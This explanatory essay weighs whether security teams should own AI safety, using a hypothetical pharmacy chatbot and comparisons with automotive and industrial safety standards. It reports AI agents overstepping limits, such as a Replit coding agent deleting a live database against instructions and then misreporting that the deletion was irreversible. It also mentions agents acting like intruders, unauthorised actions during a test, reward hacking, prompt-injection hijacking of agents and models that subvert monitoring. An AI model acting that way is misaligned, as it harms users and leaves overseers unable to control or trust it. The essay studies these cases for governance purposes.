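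Fastly points out that CISOs usually don't own the systems they secure or make the decisions that create the risk. If the pharmacy makes its CISO accountable for the chatbot's medical advice and changes nothing else, customer service still writes the chatbot's instructions and the provider still updates the model. Customer service might let the chatbot answer questions about children's medicines to shorten the pharmacists' long phone queue. The CISO would be blamed for a wrong dose, so customer service would have little reason to pay a pharmacist to check the answers. The CISO could object if she heard about the change in time, but if customer service ignored her, she could do little more than record her objection.

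Something like this seems to be happening with breaches. Fastly says that 94% of organisations have made changes in response to the CISO's growing accountability, and that many of these add documentation, scrutiny or legal protection. Such changes may help after an incident, but they do little to prevent one.

The pharmacy could let the CISO switch the chatbot off without customer service's consent. This would give her some control, but she would be tempted to use it too often, because she would answer for every wrong dose and get no credit for the good advice parents received at midnight. Somebody who cares about both the errors and the good advice has to decide how many errors are acceptable. Consultants disagree about who that is. BCG's *Cybersecurity at AI Speed Requires Synchronization* makes the CISO responsible for the company's appetite for cybersecurity risk and for specifying when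 security can step in, while technology teams are responsible for carrying out many of the rules. Deloitte leaves corporate risk thresholds to business leaders. BCG's arrangement makes sense for stolen records, but a CISO has no special insight into how often a chatbot may get a dose wrong.

### Planning for failure

Harriet Farlow, who worked in Australian signals intelligence and founded an AI security company, argues that security professionals have spent decades learning to work under attack. They are used to asking what happens when incentives fail or a trusted person proves untrustworthy, and they have established methods for testing systems and responding to incidents. She thinks AI can't be safe unless it is also secure.

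*AI Safety Is Just Security Engineering With Extra Steps*, by an engineer who used to work in NATO cyber defence, goes further. He argues that security engineers decide what a system must never do, build controls to prevent it and watch for violations, rather than hoping the system will behave. He would treat AI the same way. His list of threats includes confident wrong answers and models that work worse in some languages or for some groups of people, so he is claiming that security covers malfunctions and some diffuse harm as well as attacks.

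His remedies for wrong answers, such as narrower tasks and human review of important decisions, are reasonable. But someone still has to write down what the system must never do, and a security engineer's list would probably omit the inhaler reply. His background may even mislead him about attacks. He calls prompt injection "SQL injection for the AI era", the comparison that the NCSC's David C considers dangerous.

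A commentator in SC Media objects that when agents fail, "they don't fail like adversaries. They fail like industrial accidents." He cites Anthropic research that found that on harder tasks with longer chains of reasoning, models' failures came mostly from incoherence rather than from consistently pursuing a wrong goal. The researchers imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. Someone trained to ask what an opponent wants would learn little about such a failure by asking that question.

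The incidents of 2026 only partly support him, because OpenAI's agents spent days pursuing the same goal and adapted to obstacles much as an intruder would. So the habit of planning for failure is most useful against attack, misuse and misaligned action. It helps with malfunctions if the team also learns hazard analysis, and does little about diffuse harm.

Farlow also identifies a problem with priorities. In her experience, security staff work on preventing ransomware, compliance breaches and damage to the company's reputation because that is what employers pay them to do. People who take her company's course often finish it alarmed about AI safety, though she admits her view may be biased. If she is right, security staff could learn to care about a wider range of harms, but their employers would have to give them time for it.

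### Standing outside the product team

Givre's objection to developers testing their own systems also applies to the customer-service department, because it chose the chatbot and benefits from it. Security is normally a separate department with no sales target. Delcourt notes that even a chief AI officer is likely to have conflicts of interest, because they may have to both promote and restrain AI.

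This argument applies to all five classes, since a department that wants to launch a product has a reason to play down every kind of harm. However, it is an argument for independence, which the legal or compliance department can also provide. Security also loses some of its independence once it builds the safeguards, because it is then judging its own work, as when the security team both runs the filter on the chatbot's answers and decides whether the filter is good enough.

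An independent reviewer must also know what to look for. Delcourt, who works in security, warns that a team excellent at protecting networks and passwords may not be equipped to notice that a medical triage model "quietly disadvantages a class of patients". Some problems are also harder to see from a distance. He cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's observation that organisations under pressure to save money and effort drift towards unsafe practices, usually without anyone deciding to. At the pharmacy, a supervisor who used to read every large refund claim might start approving them in batches, and a colleague at the next desk would probably notice before the security team did.

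### Turning a policy into a limit

A company's policy on responsible AI can have no effect on what its agents do unless someone enforces it. Security engineers can do that, for example by making the payment system reject a forbidden payment. Palo Alto Networks' *The AI Imperative* argues that the security industry should build controls that "make enforcement of any rule possible". It compares them to seat belts, which every car must have even though few people buy a car for them.

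Jeffrey Snover, an engineer and a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gives an extreme example in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*. An app in a television comedy looks at a photograph and answers only "hot dog" or "not hot dog". The app can't do anything else, however intelligent the model inside it is and whatever its goals are. The engineer has made the system safe without making the model trustworthy.

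But the pharmacy wants its chatbot to do more than that. It could restrict the chatbot to 50 answers approved by a pharmacist, which might be wise for questions about doses. But if the model composes its own replies, a limit can't block only the dangerous ones. Red Hat's *Mitigating AI's new risk frontier* says a harmful output is usually a safety issue rather than a traditional security flaw, and recommends continuous testing for such outputs. Forrester's *CISOs Have Plenty Of Work To Do In An AI-Driven Future* adds that traditional controls can't scale to oversee hundreds of autonomous agents and don't judge the agents' decisions. Forrester concludes that the CISO's job should grow to include assurance that AI outcomes are correct, which would require rather different staff.

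Enforced limits cover attack, misuse, malfunction and misaligned action when the harm is an action that a rule can describe, but they do almost nothing about diffuse harm.

### When a mistake becomes an unauthorised action

NHI Mgmt Group's *Why do AI safety failures become security issues so quickly?* argues that once a company connects a model to its tools and data, "safety and security merge into one control problem". NHI Mgmt Group sells a course on managing the accounts that programs use, so this conclusion suits its business. But the summer's break-ins fit the argument well, and so does an earlier accident. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live database, although its user had told it to change nothing without permission. It then wrongly said the deletion was irreversible. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, a standard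 security measure.

The argument works well for attacks, misaligned actions, and malfunctions like this one. It also covers misuse when a user gets an agent to exceed its authority. It doesn't cover diffuse harm or a user who asks a model for dangerous information.

But new permissions also make some failures harder for security to recognise. Before the pharmacy let its agent issue refunds, any refund by the agent would have been unauthorised and set off an alarm. Now a wrong refund looks the same in the log as a right one. As agents gain permissions, they can reach more systems and do more unauthorised damage, but they can also do more damage within their permissions. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of damage is growing faster, and the claim that security will handle a rising share of safety failures depends on the answer.

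### The "factory-gate fallacy"

All five arguments assume that the pharmacy needs its own owner for AI safety, though it might prefer to leave safety to the company that trained the model. Delcourt calls leaving it to the developer the "factory-gate fallacy", the idea that safety is finished where the thing is made. He argues that safety depends on both the system and the place where people use it. The developer doesn't know the pharmacy's returns policy or that its courier scans parcels too early, so it can't anticipate the resulting hazards. Similarly, companies that rent computing from a cloud provider learned that the provider protects the machines but they have to protect what they put on them.

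Snover reaches much the same view using the example of a hard disk. He says it makes no sense to ask whether a disk is safe until you know whether it holds a hospital's only copy of its patient records. Similarly, he thinks a chatbot that occasionally invents a film quotation is probably fine, but one that occasionally invents a drug dose is not. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that safety depends largely on the setting, with a few exceptions.

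The factory-gate argument has important exceptions. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that it's unhelpful to rule out either entirely. Delcourt concedes that a deployer can't make up for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. A pharmacy also can't repair training that taught a model to cheat. So the argument shows that deployers need people who understand AI safety, but developers still have their own share of the work.

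Delcourt cites a survey of 2,527 business decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company, as evidence that these people make a difference. Among organisations running AI agents that communicate with customers, 74% had shut one down or rolled one back. The figure was 81% among those with the most mature governance, which he thinks is because they notice more failures. But they might also run more agents, or have improved their governance because an agent failed, so the seven-point difference is weak evidence for his claim.

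The argument also doesn't support ownership by the security department in particular. Delcourt wants the knowledge spread throughout the organisation and calls the governance, risk and compliance team "a fine initial owner".

### A company with no safety staff

Security ownership is easiest to defend at a company that wants to run agents but trains no models and employs no safety specialists. The security team would be accountable for what those agents do. It would know which agents exist and what each can access, and it would have the power to suspend any of them even if the department using it objected.

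The complaint about accountability without control is much weaker in such a company. It controls an agent mostly through permissions, monitoring and an off switch, and its security staff already run controls like these for other software. A safety researcher hired to own AI safety instead would have to ask the security staff to make most of the changes.

The team would still lack medical knowledge, but an owner with stop authority can insist on getting it. The CISO doesn't have to recognise the inhaler problem herself if she refuses to let the agent answer customers until a pharmacist has reviewed the kinds of mail it will receive. She would need to know that such problems exist, which is much easier to learn than pharmacy.

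The realistic alternatives are also weaker here than at a large company. The department that bought the agent has an interest in keeping it running. A compliance team would be more independent, and might be better at asking whether customers are getting what they are owed, but few compliance officers could revoke an agent's credentials in the middle of the night. In many companies, if security didn't own AI safety, nobody would. Delcourt suggests this is partly because each company assumes the supplier is handling it, and partly because the people who decide to use an AI system often aren't the ones it would hurt.

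Even this version requires staff. For a system that affects fewer than 1,000 people a week, Delcourt would accept one part-time owner who has the authority to halt it and can consult someone else. Above that, he wants full-time staff in proportion to the system's reach. The refund agent gets 20,000 requests a day, well above his threshold, so the pharmacy would have to hire someone or take a security engineer off other work.

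## What is the case against security ownership?

The pharmacy could hire someone, make its CISO accountable for AI safety and let her halt any agent. She might still be the wrong person for that role because of whose interests she protects, how she treats secrets, what she knows or which harms she considers.

### Whose interests does a security team protect?

A security team mainly protects what belongs to its employer, such as computers, records, money and reputation. AI safety also covers people outside the organisation, and protecting them can cost the organisation money. Suppose a pharmacist discovers that the pharmacy's chatbot has told 40 parents over two months to give a toddler an adult dose. Some parents may have written the dose on the packet and could use it again. Warning all 40 would protect their children, but it would also invite lawsuits and bad press. A CISO whose job is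 to limit damage to the pharmacy therefore has a reason to fix the chatbot without telling the parents.

In *Who Should Own AI Risk at Your Organization?*, HackerOne's deputy CISO, Blake Entrekin, treats AI safety risks largely as matters of ethics and brand reputation. His examples include a chatbot that teaches someone how to harm another person. But reputation is a poor guide to harm. DPD's chatbot embarrassed the company by swearing, though it hurt nobody. Harm also damages a company's reputation only if the public finds out, and a child's death from a wrong dose might never make the news.

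Security staff can reply that they already protect customers. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* tells outside testers who find other people's personal data to stop, delete it and report it immediately. In 2025, American government testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker impersonate a user on other websites. An attack would have harmed users rather than OpenAI, yet OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the work as an ordinary part of product security. Privacy teams go further, since they may have to stop their own company from using data it wants to use. Entrekin has often seen companies make the privacy team responsible for AI risk, even when their models handle no personal data.

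The reply works best for leaks, partly because many countries legally require a company that loses people's personal data to tell them. A CISO then doesn't need to persuade anyone that a warning is good for business, but she might need to after the 40 wrong doses. Outsiders also aren't always customers, since the people an escaped agent harms may never have dealt with the company that built it.

Other departments would have the same conflict, though. Lawyers would worry about lawsuits, and customer service would worry about complaints. So this objection applies to any accountable owner the company judges only by damage to itself. The pharmacy could largely address it by writing a duty to outsiders into the CISO's job and letting her warn customers without anyone's permission.

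### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Security teams try to keep secrets, but safety research needs outsiders to check a company's claims. These aims conflicted when OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, though the two sides disagree about what happened.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, by Wall Street Journal reporters in Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account. On 1 September, The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused", and within weeks the company was investigating the leak. Its security team suspected that the three researchers had passed details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the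 investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR study the Hugging Face attack. They saw that some of the three had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three.

OpenAI cites its rules on sensitive information and denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders described a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' open letter, according to Financial Express. OpenAI later told the Journal that Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings.

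All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had done wrong. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning, over several months, that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

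Balesni wrote a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

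Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a rule and also be inconvenient. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the researchers' letter, in which they say employees no longer know where they stand. That worry is reasonable whichever account is right, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly which message or document broke the rules.

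If one executive ran both safety and leak investigations, a researcher who wanted an outside opinion would have to ask the department that might later ask to search his phone. But pressure for secrecy at OpenAI also came from outside the security department. During the Hugging Face investigation, Mia Glaese, the head of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. This dispute happened even though OpenAI had already placed safety under research.

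Security also has a tradition of outside scrutiny. In its disclosure policy, OpenAI promises not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith. They must keep the details confidential until its security team authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. That delay suits a software flaw, which the company can fix in the meantime. A design that hides a model's reasoning can't be patched, and its details stay valuable for as long as competitors lack them. Waiting 90 days wouldn't settle a dispute over whether anyone should build it.

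### What may outside evaluators see?

In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Anthropic had said it would set up a similar programme, and announced the first such access on 15 October.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. Six people from METR have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.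 Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. Two have described their terms in some detail. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

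| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff see, apart from the three exclusions | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share what they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk, apart from the exclusions | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Pre-approved researchers |
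| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

Of the other two assessors, METR will begin with one large training run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

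Limits on assessors' access to staff and their conversations may matter more than limits on access to files. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In early July, an assessor who could speak only to approved staff might easily have missed the few people at OpenAI who knew about the agents' message board. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to meet other staff, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

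Anthropic's terms are much more generous, but they exclude model architecture, the subject that worried the dismissed OpenAI researchers. METR can presumably see whether a finished model still writes out its reasoning, but it would have more trouble judging whether a planned model will. Anthropic says architecture has a high risk of leaking. That is a legitimate security reason for excluding it, but also a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

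People who work in security don't all prefer secrecy. John Strand, who owns a security-testing firm, called Anthropic's arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought it didn't go far enough. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Krell replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that those banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

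Secrecy is still probably the best argument against making the head of security the accountable owner at a frontier developer. She would be responsible both for preventing leaks and for convincing outsiders that the models are safe, and the evidence those outsiders want is often what she has to protect. A head of research has a similar conflict. Transluce's terms address part of it by letting Transluce bring access disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The argument is weak for the pharmacy, which has no secret architecture and could show an outside pharmacist its chatbot's conversations with the names removed.

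### Harms that a security engineer can't recognise

A security engineer can establish whether someone stole a customer's records, but even establishing that some other harms have happened requires someone from a different profession.

Suppose a young woman asks a pharmacy's chatbot about laxatives several times a week. Each answer matches the package leaflet, and no single conversation looks alarming. A clinician who read a month of the conversations might suspect an eating disorder.

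Social scientists would be more useful than security professionals to a company that sells a companion chatbot and wants to know whether it makes people lonelier. Finding that heavy users are lonely would prove little, because people who were already lonely may be more likely to use it. The company would need a comparison group. It could, for example, offer the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the people on a waiting list and interview both halves months later.

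The pharmacy would need a statistician to evaluate the refund agent. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 4% of valid claims from customers who write fluently and 6% from those who struggle to write. If the pharmacy checked 200 valid claims from each group, it would expect 8 wrongful refusals in the first group and 12 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 1,900 valid claims from each group. Even then, the check would miss everyone who gave up before making a claim.

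The pharmacy would also need to know which customers struggle to write. A security or privacy team would normally advise against recording that, because data a company doesn't hold can't leak. The statistician's advice and the security team's are both sensible, and the accountable owner would have to choose between them. A CISO may well give the statistician's too little weight because she has spent her career on the security side.

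No single profession can recognise all these harms. A pharmacist, for example, would be a poor judge of prompt injection. Even understanding the flaws in ChatGPT Agent took both people who understood conventional hacking and people who understood AI agents. The government's testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block an attack. But when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time.

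Entrekin wants a council of department heads, led by the senior privacy official, to make the larger decisions about AI risk. He says product, legal, privacy, public relations and marketing all have a claim to parts of AI safety, but that nobody will take responsibility for it if they all own it together. However, a council without a pharmacist would still miss an error such as a wrong drug dose.

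So the difference in expertise is mostly an argument against security working alone. It is an argument against making the CISO the accountable owner when the main decision belongs to another field, such as when a hospital that uses AI to read scans decides how many missed cancers to accept to spare other patients unnecessary biopsies.

### What happened when governments dropped the word "safety"?

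A security team could have access to all these experts and still give their concerns low priority. Critics raised a similar worry in February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That month, Britain and the United States declined to sign an international declaration calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. By September, the American AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with neither "safety" nor "security" in its name.

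Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, written soon after the British change, raised the concern that a narrow definition of safety might leave out biased decisions. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne thought Britain appeared to be continuing some safety work, such as preventing AI from generating child sexual abuse material. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, worried that people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship. But he doubted the new names would make much difference, because he thought earlier efforts had been largely ineffective.

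These were early guesses, and the evidence since then is mixed. In September 2025, OpenAI described joint work on biological misuse and the security of its products, and CAISI was evaluating its models in cyber, chemical and biological, and other areas relevant to national security. This fits a security agenda, although a frontier developer would naturally write about the work it took part in. But in August 2026 the British institute reported on unauthorised actions that Mythos 5 took during a test, a case of misaligned action with no human attacker, so the institute's new name hasn't confined its work to human adversaries. Neither example involves biased decisions or the slow effects of normal use, where the critics expected the losses.

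Companies can narrow their agenda in a similar way without renaming anything. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new vulnerabilities in two of its open-weight models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, welcomed the invitation to outsiders but noted that the contest did not emphasise abuse material, misinformation or unhealthy attachments to chatbots. Security researchers value novelty because a known flaw should already have a fix. Unhealthy attachment to chatbots may be a known problem that remains unfixed, and reporting more cases of it would win no prize. OpenAI could still study these harms by other means, since one contest isn't its whole safety programme.

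Harriet Farlow thinks attention has shifted towards stopping foreign states from stealing models, and fears that governments will come to treat AI as a strategic asset. That could create pressure to release systems faster, accept more risk and concentrate power in a few laboratories. She compares this to the 1990s, when governments argued that strong encryption endangered national security and asked for special ways to get around it, which criminals could also have used.

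Farlow accepts that governments have a role in AI security and wants security professionals more involved in AI safety, so her warning isn't an argument against giving them responsibility. It applies mainly to governments and frontier developers. The warning would matter if a frontier developer's head of security came to treat a foreign competitor's progress as the main danger, because delaying a release for more safety tests would then seem risky.

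The pharmacy's AI safety agenda could narrow just because the security team kept its existing severity scale, which might give a lethal wrong answer a score of zero. To avoid this, the pharmacy can decide which harms count before it chooses an owner, with a pharmacist and a customer representative helping to write the list. A CISO could then be accountable for every harm on the list.

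## How have other industries divided safety from security?

Carmakers, airlines and industrial plants also have to prevent both accidents and attacks. They generally rely on two groups of specialists and expect them to share their findings. Safety engineers from these industries, whose profession is preventing accidents in complicated systems, are a third candidate for the accountable owner, besides the CISO and the AI researcher.

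### Two causes of brake failure

Carmakers follow one standard for failures in a car's computers and another for remote attacks on them. Either can disable the brakes and put the driver in the same danger.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), part of a series called ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. The safety team first describes what the system does and where its boundaries are. For each hazardous event, the team estimates how often people are exposed to it, how badly it could hurt them, and whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm. Together, these estimates give a level from A to D, with D the most demanding. The team then sets a safety goal, and engineers derive detailed requirements from it. Before production starts, the company needs a safety case with evidence that the car meets its safety goals, and reviews by people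 somewhat independent of the developers.

ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), or ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks. The security team rates each risk by how easy the attack would be and how much harm it would do. It also writes a "cybersecurity case", which argues from evidence that the risks are not unreasonable. After the sale, the company has to keep managing vulnerabilities until it stops supporting the car. Carmakers and suppliers must also agree on who does which part of the security work. A similar agreement would help the pharmacy when it has to establish whether a wrong dose came from its own filter or from the provider's model.

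Neither standard properly covers a car whose camera works as designed but doesn't recognise a pedestrian in fog. A third standard, ISO 21448, covers what Model Engineering Solutions' *Differences and synergies between functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity* calls "functional insufficiencies". Its goal is to make known dangerous situations less harmful and leave as few unknown ones as possible. The chatbot's wrong dose is much more like the camera's mistake than a brake computer failure, because no part broke and nobody attacked the system.

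The table matches the five classes of harm to these standards. The match is rough because the standards' committees were not thinking of chatbots.

| Class of harm | Example with a car | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the system | Someone disables the brakes remotely | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Misuse by a user | A driver deliberately hits a pedestrian | None of the three; mostly criminal law |
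| Malfunction | The brake computer fails, or the camera misses a pedestrian | ISO 26262 for the computer, ISO 21448 for the camera |
| Misaligned action | No close equivalent | None |
| Diffuse harm from normal use | Traffic jams | None of the three |

The gap for misaligned action comes from how safety and security are defined. ISO/SAE 21434 defines an attacker as a "person, group, or organization", so an AI agent that broke into other computers on its own initiative wouldn't count as an attacker. Its behavior might not count as a malfunction either, if training had rewarded that behavior.

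### What the two teams must tell each other

*Threat/Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2021) describes how a carmaker's safety team traditionally analyses hazards while its security team analyses threats. Dividing the work this way can leave some risks unnoticed. For example, the safety team may trust a speed sensor because it rarely breaks, while the security team knows that an attacker could forge the sensor's readings but doesn't know that the brakes depend on them.

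ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity, such as functional safety and privacy, and to maintain communication channels with them. Its examples of information to share include threats, hazards, each team's goals, and security requirements that conflict with safety requirements.

ISO 26262 has a similar rule on the safety side. Ward (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, finds it interesting that the rule appears among the requirements for a safety culture. He adds that the annex describing where the safety and security processes meet is only informative, so companies don't have to follow it. In the same email discussion, Martyn Thomas complained that a duty to consider security leaves developers and assessors searching for an approved way to show they have done so. ISO/SAE 21434, published two years later, partly addresses this complaint,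 but its list of what to exchange is also only an example.

A rule like this would have required OpenAI to give the staff who saw the agents' message board in May a way to tell the people handling the July incident about it, though that alone might not have prevented the attack.

### Plants, aircraft and hospital pumps

Industrial plants also have separate standards for safety and security. IEC 61508, which the car industry adapted into ISO 26262, covers functional safety, and IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. Engineers using IEC 62443 group equipment with similar security needs into zones, control the connections between zones, and set a security level for each. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Mastering cross divisional cybersecurity risk management in the automotive industry*, these concepts don't fit neatly with vehicle engineering, so a company that builds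 cars in an automated factory has to reconcile the two itself.

In aviation, both manufacturers and operators have safety staff. Airlines, air traffic control providers and maintenance firms must each run a formal safety management system. Regulators also check how people and machines work together. A pilot qualified on a Boeing 767 can't fly an Airbus 340 without more training, according to Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017), in *Standardisation and Certification of the ‘Internet of Things’*. Boeing gave its 757 and 767 the same cockpit layout, so pilots can qualify on both at once.

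Hospitals have no such protection. Leverett and colleagues describe an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein. The keys that raise and lower the dose are 2 and 0 on some versions, but 5 and 0 on others with the same model number. The researchers cite work suggesting that hard-to-use medical devices kill about as many people as road accidents do. Yet they could find no case of the FDA, the American regulator, recalling an infusion pump for this reason.

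In 2015, however, the FDA told hospitals to stop using a different pump, a year after a researcher showed that an attacker could change its dose over Wi-Fi. Leverett and colleagues knew of no cyberattack that had yet killed a hospital patient. The FDA was right to act on the second pump, but by not acting on the confusing controls, it responded faster to a possible attack than to a common mistake. That is worrying for anyone who wants security to own AI safety, because the wrong dose from the pharmacy's chatbot is a mistake.

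### When safety and security conflict

A fire-safety engineer wants an office door to unlock when the power fails, so that people can get out. A security engineer wants it to stay locked, because a burglar could cut the power. A door that always opens from the inside but needs a key from the outside satisfies both. This solution is easy to find once somebody has written down both requirements, but a team that knew only one would have no reason to look for it.

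Some conflicts between safety and security become visible only after a rule takes effect. The body that sets reliability rules for the American electricity grid required power companies to protect critical plants against cyberattacks, but didn't let them pass the cost on to customers. A plant counted as critical if it could start up while the rest of the grid was down, which often required a diesel generator. Leverett and colleagues recount that plant managers removed the generators to avoid the cost of complying. This left fewer plants that could restart the grid after an attack or an ordinary blackout.

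Security patches cause a more persistent conflict. Safety regulators traditionally test a product before it goes on sale and approve the version they tested. A patch changes that version, so the manufacturer has to either repeat at least some of the tests, which takes time and money, or leave a known security hole open to keep the approval valid.

Leverett and colleagues expected this problem to spread as manufacturers put networked computers into cars, medical devices and household goods. They asked who would patch the software in 2030, 2040 or 2050 for a car sold in 2020. Google, by comparison, stopped supporting its Nexus phones after three years. Carmakers test software on a rig that contains all of a car's computers and simulates driving. Each rig costs at least $50,000, and manufacturers would rather rebuild old rigs for new models than keep hundreds for decades. Leverett and colleagues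 suspected that regulators would have to force carmakers to keep patching.

The pharmacy has the same problem whenever its provider updates the model. The update may make the chatbot more secure, but the pharmacist tested the old version.

### Who should absorb whom?

Leverett and colleagues conclude that safety and security are merging because safety increasingly depends on security updates. They want the regulators who already handle cars, medical devices and energy to acquire security expertise, with help from a new European agency, rather than hand safety to security specialists. Their reason is that most of the work depends on the details of each industry.

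Leverett and colleagues also distrust the priorities of security agencies. Britain planned to put a smart electricity meter with a remote off switch in every home. After they questioned the plan in 2010, the intelligence agency GCHQ helped redesign the meters' security. They say GCHQ focused on stopping a hostile state from shutting down the grid. It paid much less attention to whether customers could steal electricity or power companies could cheat customers, even though the electricity regulator was worried about fraud. GCHQ was probably right to put the grid first, but somebody also had to protect the customers.

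Industry then had few people who could do both jobs. Leverett and colleagues estimated that a large maker of power equipment might have three or four security specialists among 10,000 engineers. They wanted the "two tribes" to learn from each other by working on shared problems. Cambridge had already begun teaching first-year students safety and security in one course.

### One method for both?

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, goes further in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), where she proposes one definition that covers both fields and new methods that analyse them together.

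The argument for this is that investigators may never learn whether a loss was accidental or deliberate, and a good design would prevent it either way. For example, if the refund agent refuses a valid claim because of a false delivery record, it makes no difference to the customer whether the courier scanned the parcel too early or a thief altered the record. The pharmacy can solve both problems by requiring better evidence of delivery.

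A team using this approach would list the losses it can't accept and work through STPA's steps once. It would wait until the last step to consider deliberate causes, alongside accidental ones. The team then doesn't have to guess at the start who might attack, and it finds conflicts like the locked door early, while the design is still easy to change.

Packt's *A unified versus integrated approach*, from a handbook on car security, says that disjointed work on safety and security is self-evidently inefficient, but that the choice between one unified method and two coordinated ones isn't obvious. The STPA list in the pharmacy's analysis was vague about attacks, which is a reason to keep some specialist methods. A shared method still needs people with different knowledge. Its main benefit is probably the shared list of losses, which would stop either team from leaving out harms it finds unfamiliar.

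### The safety engineer's claim

Safety engineering is at least 70 years old. Its practitioners analyse hazards, write safety cases, study how people use machines and investigate accidents. Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) describes how this practice varies between industries. In 2026, one practitioner asked why people in his field were so little involved in AI safety.

He argued that nuclear power and aviation are safer because their institutions are built on the assumption that complex systems will fail in ways no individual can predict, not because their engineers are cleverer. In those industries, developers have to make an explicit safety case, somebody independent challenges it, and the people who make critical decisions are legally accountable for them. He thought frontier AI developers relied too much on benchmarks, red teaming and their own published policies, whereas nobody would accept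 a new nuclear reactor just because the company's own staff had tested it thoroughly.

This criticism was already a little unfair to Google DeepMind, whose 2025 framework required a safety case for its most capable models. Independent scrutiny has also improved since Anthropic gave METR access to its internal systems. But developers still choose their evaluators, and Leverett and colleagues warn that a company seeking a security test to help sell its product will look for the most lenient laboratory. The criticism about legal accountability is stronger. European law has long prevented manufacturers from disclaiming liability for injuries caused by defective products, while the software industry spent decades resisting liability. California's suit against OpenAI may test how far a developer is legally responsible for unsafe testing.

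A safety engineer would have some advantages over a CISO as the accountable owner. He would expect harm even without an attacker, so he'd be more likely to look for something like the inhaler case. He would also recognise reward hacking, because engineers who specify autonomous machines routinely ask what happens if the machine follows an instruction in the narrowest or most inconvenient way. But the same practitioner admits that many safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is, and doesn't claim that safety cases would solve it. A safety engineer would also need a security specialist to explain how attackers behave.

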